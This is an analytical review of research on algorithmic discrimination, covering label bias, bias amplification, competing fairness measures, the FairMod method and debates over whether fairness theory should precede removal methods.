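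Ceccon and colleagues warn that adding more people from a disadvantaged group can do harm if their labels are biased. When a fifth of the labels were changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. But the improvement exceeded its standard deviation in only one of the six, so this part of the evidence is weak. The tests also treat the original labels as correct, which nobody can confirm for records like COMPAS.

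If training labels are wrong, a method that reduces discrimination may also make a model more accurate. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) cite experiments on simulated data in which Wick and colleagues found this, measuring accuracy against unbiased outcomes. The same method could appear to reduce accuracy if the model were tested against the biased labels.

Blum and Stangl proved that, under certain conditions, training with an equalised odds constraint can recover the best possible model from data in which a group is under-represented. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* and found that the recovery required a considerable amount of data. With smaller datasets and little or moderate under-representation, a model trained with the constraint did no better than one trained without it.

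The constraint also worked poorly on other faults. When base rates differ, for example, the best possible model may violate equalised odds, so a model that has to satisfy the constraint cannot match it. In a separate demonstration, removing the correlation between the protected attribute and the other columns seemed to improve the model when it was tested on the damaged data, but made little difference when it was tested on the undamaged data.

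### Recent evidence of amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a model makes a disparity larger. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of programs that grade English learners' work, measures it as the disparity in the model's output minus the disparity in the data. If managers' decisions have a mean difference of 0.20 and a model's have 0.25, the amplification is 0.05. Other studies use different baselines, so their figures are not directly comparable.

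In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods to separate the bias in ProPublica's COMPAS data from the bias a model adds. They report that logistic regression made the racial bias in the data worse. They call the data COMPAS's training data, but reporters assembled it from scores COMPAS had already given and from later arrests. The result therefore shows how logistic regression behaves on these records, but not how COMPAS came to produce its scores.

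Liu and colleagues' models had narrowed the gap in data from the same source. Both results can be right. Liu and colleagues predicted high COMPAS scores, which were rare, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai studied reoffending, which was much more common in the data. A model can erase a gap when few people have the outcome and widen it when about half do, as with the hiring rules based only on sex.

Wrong labels can distort the measurement of a model's bias as well as the model itself. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined a program that outlines tumours on medical scans and performed worse for younger patients. The gap was 0.056 when measured against imperfect labels and 0.040 when measured against more reliable ones, so the imperfect labels exaggerated it by 40%. Training on the imperfect labels also amplified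 the bias. Unequal numbers did not cause the gap, because the training data had as many younger patients as older ones. Tumours in the younger group were larger and more varied, but balancing the cases by difficulty did not reduce the gap.

A model's design also affects how much it discriminates. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared a single model for two groups with a separate model for each. They define amplification as a larger gap between the groups' errors under the single model than under the separate models. They show mathematically that this can happen even when the groups are equal in size and the data contain no misleading correlations. Stopping training early, or choosing a suitable penalty on large weights, can reduce the effect, but a larger model does not always close the gap. Their theory covers linear models, some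 of which they use as simplified neural networks, and it concerns errors rather than acceptance rates. Still, it supports one part of Liu and colleagues' argument, that two firms with the same data can have models that discriminate to different degrees.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the effects of group membership in real survey data with the effects implied by language models' answers. Depending on the model, between 15% and 44% of the effects were larger in the answers than in the data. No model consistently reduced the effects, and even the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, changed most of them substantially. Some effects changed direction. In one survey, members of minorities were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana than otherwise similar people in the majority, but a model's answers implied that they were more likely to.

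The models' answers were compared with these surveys, which were not the models' training text. A model whose answers exaggerate a real difference may be repeating an exaggeration that was already common in its training text. To tell whether the model repeated the exaggeration or introduced it, a researcher would need a data score for that text, but computing one requires a column of outcomes, which text does not have.

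## The argument for foundations first, and the replies

In 2015 Žliobaitė asked the European Research Council to fund a theory of how algorithms come to discriminate. The proposal reached the interview round but did not win a grant, and Žliobaitė later published it as a position paper. Liu and colleagues took a similar but milder position in 2018. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. People who detect discrimination and people who remove it both start from a measure that they take as given.
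2. Measures disagree with one another, and they respond to things other than unfair treatment, such as the number of places available.
3. A method can therefore improve a score without improving anyone's treatment.
4. Researchers should therefore understand the measures, and the ways models come to discriminate, before they build more methods.

The first three steps are sound. Suppose the firm in the hiring example halves its recruitment, to 10 women and 20 men. Its mean difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10, although women are still half as likely as men to be hired. A removal method that cut hiring in this way would therefore appear to reduce discrimination.

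The fourth step can be read in two ways. The weaker claim is that researchers should know how a measure behaves before they use it to judge or design a method. The stronger claim is that they should hold back new methods until a general theory exists. The first three steps support the weaker claim, but the stronger one also needs evidence that a theory will arrive fairly soon and that imperfect methods do little good in the meantime.

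Liu and colleagues support only the weak version. They turn from detection and removal to "the fundamental side" of both, but end by naming a general method for achieving fairness as their next project. Žliobaitė goes further, without calling for a halt. Žliobaitė accepts that case-by-case repairs work in the short run, but wants a theory to replace them in the long run.

### Measure, explain, prevent

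Žliobaitė's programme has three stages, and each depends on the one before.

The first is to agree on how to measure discrimination. Žliobaitė suggests examining how a model ranks people instead of how many it accepts, perhaps with something like the ROC curve, a standard tool for judging rankings at every possible cut-off. One measure of this kind is the chance that a randomly chosen man ranks above a randomly chosen woman. It is 0.5 if the ranking favours neither sex and 1 if every man ranks above every woman. The number of jobs available doesn't affect it.

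This solves the problem of the changing number of places but can understate bias at the top of the ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 20 men rank in the top 20, and everyone else is in random order. The chance that a man ranks above a woman is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60, which looks like a mild bias, but if the firm has 20 jobs, no woman gets one.

The second stage is to explain how models come to discriminate. Researchers would add known amounts of prejudice to artificial data, or leave out attributes or people, and then try to explain the results mathematically. Ceccon and colleagues later did much of the experimental part. Žliobaitė wanted this stage to produce a checklist that a bank could apply to a credit model before building it.

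Žliobaitė proposes preventing discrimination by changing the criterion used in training. Training would sort similar people into clusters and avoid large errors in one direction within any cluster, even if overall accuracy fell a little, instead of simply minimising total errors. This single criterion might replace the many constraints that researchers had been adding algorithm by algorithm.

But this criterion also involves choosing a measure. If the clusters were women and men, it would show no difference between the sexes in the hiring example, because the firm makes the same number of each kind of mistake about women and men, although it turns away a larger share of the qualified women. Smaller clusters might reveal the problem, depending on how they are drawn. If no criterion based on accuracy alone works, Žliobaitė plans to add constraints that use the protected attribute, as existing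 methods already did.

The proposal's sharpest criticism of those methods is that they were "treating the symptoms instead of curing the disease". Each one suited a particular algorithm, task and type of discrimination, and few worked elsewhere. This was a fair description in 2015, but it is less accurate now because Agarwal and colleagues' method works with any algorithm that accepts weighted records, and separate cut-offs work with any model that produces scores. The criticism still partly applies, because someone has to choose what these methods equalise.

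Žliobaitė also hoped to show that fairness need not reduce accuracy. This is realistic if the records are wrong, because removing the disparity can then also correct mistakes. Kamiran and Calders proved that equal acceptance rates must reduce accuracy if the records are right but base rates differ, and no new theory could change that.

With other measures, the loss of accuracy can be small. Dai and Xiao cite a 2021 study in which Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani narrowed gaps in true-positive rates across several public-policy tasks with almost no loss of precision. The proposal expresses caution about this hope, and states that a criterion that merely kept the loss of accuracy low would still be worth having.

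### FairMod

In November 2018, the same month as its foundational paper, the team also released a removal method in *FairMod* (Liu, Li and colleagues). The 2019 date printed on *FairMod* is a mistake.

FairMod adjusts the yes-or-no predictions of a finished model. It handles several protected attributes together because closing a gap between the sexes can widen one between races. The program groups people with the same explanatory attributes into strata, then divides each stratum by the model's prediction, the protected attributes and the true outcome. With three binary protected attributes, each stratum has 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 divisions. For each division, the program calculates how many predictions to flip to keep the mean difference for every protected attribute within a limit while adding few errors.

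These numbers become probabilities for new applicants. For example, if the program flips 10 of the model's 50 rejections of older black women, each older black woman the model later rejects has a one in five chance of being accepted instead. Two identical applicants may therefore get different decisions, and the firm must know everyone's protected attributes.

On the Adult data, with age, race, sex and country of birth protected, FairMod cut the discrimination scores of five models from about 0.15 to below 0.02. Their error rates rose from about 19% to between 21% and 22%. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be wrong for about 25% of people, so FairMod removed over a third of the models' accuracy advantage over that rule.

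The foundational work seems to have helped in one respect. FairMod sets its limit within each stratum, so a gap that favours women in one sector cannot cancel out a gap that favours men in another. But the evaluation shows that researchers who study measures can still be misled by one. Liu and colleagues rank their results by a new score that combines discrimination with two measures of accuracy. The printed formula adds the discrimination score to the error rate, but the published figures match only if one multiplies them. A model that accepts everyone has a discrimination score of zero, so multiplying gives it the best possible result, zero. In their foundational paper, the same researchers had warned against trusting such a model.

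### The cost of waiting

Algorithms already affect people's lives, so delaying fixes for discrimination harms people. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a language model, GritLM, chose 50 candidates from equally qualified men with typically white or typically black names. The impact ratio, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, averaged 0.763 and fell below 0.80 in 55% of the selections. With a lower threshold of 0.666, which they derived from a significance test, the share fell to 21%. Some of these cases are due to chance, because random variation alone pushes a ratio defined this way below 1. Even so, an employer who used such a tool would have reason to act before anyone settled the theory.

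Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, give examples of harm that continued for years. The health-care program that predicted cost had been in use since at least 2013, six years before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study. Several years passed before anyone noticed that face recognition worked far less well for people with darker skin. These delays happened because people had not looked at the right quantity, not because researchers were busy with theory, so the cases support better measurement as much as faster repair.

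Acting on the wrong measure can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe simulations of lending by Lydia Liu and colleagues, a different team from Jixue Liu's. Making acceptance rates equal led the bank to lend to people who could not repay, and in a substantial number of the simulations, the harm from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access to loans. To illustrate, suppose a bank gives 20 extra loans to members of a poorer group, and 12 borrowers repay while 8 default. If a default harms a borrower three times as much as a successful loan helps, the group gains 12 units and loses 24.

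Both acting and waiting can therefore do damage, but the weak version of the argument requires very little waiting. An analyst could test the mean difference on a few invented firms in an afternoon and find that it changes with the number of jobs. Under the strong version, disadvantaged groups would continue to be harmed during a delay with no known end. The health-care program shows why such a delay would be a mistake. To reduce its bias, the researchers needed to understand what the program predicted, but they did not need a general theory of discrimination.

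### What researchers learned by building methods

Much of what researchers know about the foundations came from building and comparing methods. Žliobaitė writes in the proposal that researchers have clearly demonstrated that deleting the protected attribute does not end discrimination, and cites as an example the 2010 paper that introduced a fairness-aware decision tree. Liu and colleagues used an existing removal method to produce the cleaned data for their own experiment. Cruz and Hardt developed unprocessing to compare methods that others had built. Hardt and colleagues presented the two imaginary lenders with identical statistics in the same paper as their post-processing method.

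A defender of studying foundations first can answer that building a method teaches little unless somebody asks why it worked. Hundreds of papers reported improvements over post-processing before Cruz and Hardt checked whether the comparisons were fair. Many of those researchers produced scores without learning much about what they meant.

Theory can go wrong without experiments, too. Checking the arithmetic would have exposed Liu and colleagues' faulty counterexample about correlation. Theory and experiments seem to have corrected each other, which is a reason not to finish one before starting the other. If researchers had finished measuring and explaining discrimination before trying to prevent it, they would have had fewer results to explain.

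### Assumptions that mathematics cannot supply

A deeper objection is that mathematics cannot show which measure is right. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why by separating three spaces that most papers do not distinguish. The construct space contains what an employer wants to know but nobody can observe directly, such as each applicant's ability to do the job. The observed space contains the information available instead, such as test scores and an assessor's opinion. The decision space contains the outcomes, here hired or rejected.

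Each space has a measure of distance, so that people with similar ability are close together in the construct space and people with similar files are close together in the observed space. A procedure is fair, in the researchers' sense, if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. Since nobody can observe that space, anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

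- "What you see is what you get": the files reflect people's real abilities with only small errors.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, whatever the files show.

Under the first assumption, treating people with similar files similarly is enough. If the files distort the distance between two people by at most δ, and the procedure distorts it by at most δ′, then the whole process distorts it by at most δ + δ′. Yes-or-no decisions complicate this, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Under the second assumption, giving the groups similar outcomes prevents discrimination, because groups that started out alike stay alike.

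A procedure that is right under one assumption can be wrong under the other. In the hiring example, the files record 30 qualified women and 50 qualified men. Suppose the firm has 80 jobs and considers two policies:

| Policy | If the files are right | If 50 of each sex are really qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone recorded as qualified (30 women, 50 men) | No mistakes | Rejects 20 qualified women |
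| Hire 40 women and 40 men | Hires 10 unqualified women and rejects 10 qualified men | Rejects at least 10 qualified women and 10 qualified men |

In the last column, 100 people are qualified for 80 jobs, so at least 20 must miss out. Under the first policy, all of those who do are women. The second policy shares the loss more evenly, but hiring equal numbers of men and women doesn't ensure that the firm picks the qualified women. If it fills the ten extra places at random from the 70 women recorded as unqualified, only about three of the ten will be qualified.

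The firm cannot tell from its files which column is correct. It could learn something by hiring a few of the women it would normally reject and following their work. But Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" may be a moral choice rather than a factual claim. A university may decide to treat social classes as equal because applicants did not choose their schools or neighbourhoods, and no evidence about present ability could refute that decision. Both assumptions may also be false. If 40 of the women are really qualified, the files are biased and the groups still differ, so neither guarantee applies.

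Friedler and colleagues find that methods for reducing the mean difference generally assume that the groups are equal, though this assumption is often unstated. They want researchers to state such assumptions. The finding weakens the case for a purely mathematical foundation, but it is also a foundational result, since they reached it by analysing what different procedures require. Žliobaitė had planned to rely on lawyers and social scientists to define fair treatment, and so could accept it. The hope of finding one measure for every purpose is harder to defend.

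People can still debate these assumptions systematically. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose asking what purpose fairness serves in a given setting, choosing an interpretation that suits the purpose, and only then choosing a numerical measure. They use the example of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off and that everyone should have a fair chance at desirable positions. In lending, this suggests equalising the rate of loans that people cannot repay, because those harm borrowers most. In medical diagnosis, missed illnesses may matter more. In hiring, the fair-chance principle suggests a causal test of whether applicants' backgrounds affect their prospects. The reasoning is clear but depends on accepting Rawls, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the work they draw on for these examples doesn't defend that choice.

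Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, disagrees that the right measure of fairness depends on the setting. If several measures are equally valid, companies can go "fairness shopping" for the one that suits their business. Hinsch thinks the only formal criterion of procedural fairness is that predictions should be equally reliable for each group. Hinsch argues that an estimate of someone's risk of a wrong decision should use all the available evidence, including the prediction. True-positive and false-positive rates start from people's real characteristics, which the decision-maker does not yet know.

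In the hiring example, this criterion shows that a rejected man is more likely than a rejected woman to have been rejected by mistake, even though the firm turns away a larger share of qualified women. Hinsch would reply that different base rates make such differences unavoidable. But equal treatment does not guarantee equally reliable predictions. Because of infra-marginality, a bank that applies one cut-off to everybody can still have different default rates among its female and male borrowers. The criterion also depends on correct records. If assessors wrongly marked 20 of the rejected women as unqualified, then 35 of the 80 rejections of women were wrongful, a share of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for men.

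In 2023 Hinsch defended an index based on true-positive and true-negative rates, but the new article retracts that view. Theory advances when people change their minds for good reasons, but the retraction also shows that an employer might wait a long time for a settled theory.

### Using conflicting measures together

Dai and Xiao question whether anyone needs to resolve the conflict. They argue that different measures represent different people's values, and that several measures describe fairness more completely than one could. They compare fairness with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Chess and football both have rules, and chess and tag both have winners, but no single feature is common to all games and only to games. Each measure of fairness may likewise capture only part of what people mean by the word.

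They also appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A firm that cares only about the mean difference can improve it by hiring fewer people. This no longer works if the firm must also keep the impact ratio above 0.80, because halving the number of hires in each group leaves a ratio of 0.50 unchanged. This is a good practical reason to use more than one measure.

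But the benefit comes from having different measures, whether or not they conflict. Dai and Xiao concede that they would prefer measures that were both varied and consistent, and say only that this is rarely possible. For regulators who want a clear standard, they suggest setting an acceptable range for each measure. They also propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet", a document stating what each measure covers and whose values it reflects or leaves out.

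These proposals depend on the kind of knowledge that the weak version requires. Someone who sets a tolerance of five percentage points should know that it allows large relative differences when rates are low. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that after computing a long list of measures, an auditor must still decide whether the results are acceptable, which means giving some measures more weight than others.

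### From mathematical properties to validity

Žliobaitė's simulation and Liu and colleagues' lemmas are about how a score changes when the number of places, the groups or the strata change. Some work from 2025 and 2026 is about validity, meaning whether a measure captures the unfairness it is supposed to capture. A measure can have good mathematical properties and still be invalid, as the comparison with patients' costs was in the health-care case.

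Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, adopt a four-step account of measurement from the social sciences. Researchers identify the broad concern in its setting, define it precisely, design a procedure for scoring it, and apply the procedure to data. Truong and colleagues think researchers often skip the precise definition and go straight from a worry about unfairness to a score.

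To fill the gap, they break unfairness into three parts: the benefit or harm at stake, b; the characteristics that should make no difference to it, s; and the characteristics that can justify a difference, d. A system is fair if the distribution of benefits, F, is the same for any two groups s and s′ whose members have the same d:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

In the hiring example, the benefit is a job and the characteristic that should make no difference is sex. The result depends on what counts as a justification:

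| What can justify a difference | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40% |
| Being qualified | 50% of the qualified, 7% of the unqualified | 70% of the qualified, 10% of the unqualified |
| Having a degree | 35% with a degree, 10% without | 60% with a degree, 10% without |

The first row is a test of statistical parity, and the second is a test of equalised odds. The third resembles Liu and colleagues' comparison within strata. The equation is the same in all three, and the disagreement is about d. Someone who defends the second row, for instance, must also defend the records of who was qualified.

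The problem is harder with programs that generate text or images, which are Truong and colleagues' main concern. A story or a picture has no acceptance rate, so an evaluator must first decide what counts as a harm and who suffers it. Truong and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that measures of toxic language did not account for differences in dialect and culture, and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A benchmark that relied on such a measure could give a system a lower score for writing the way those groups write.

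Truong and colleagues say that nobody should use an invalid measure, however reliable or convenient it is. This is stricter than asking researchers to understand their measures, and it could lead back to the strong version of the argument if it meant waiting for a perfect measure. Their framework makes the moral choices explicit but, as they acknowledge, does not settle them, so disputes about validity may last as long as disputes about fairness. A more workable approach is to treat validity as a matter of degree and ask whether a measure is good enough for a particular decision. For example, the four-fifths rule may be good enough to start an investigation but too crude to decide a case. Wilson and colleagues note that there is no empirical evidence that a threshold of 0.80 identifies unfairness better than 0.70 or 0.90.
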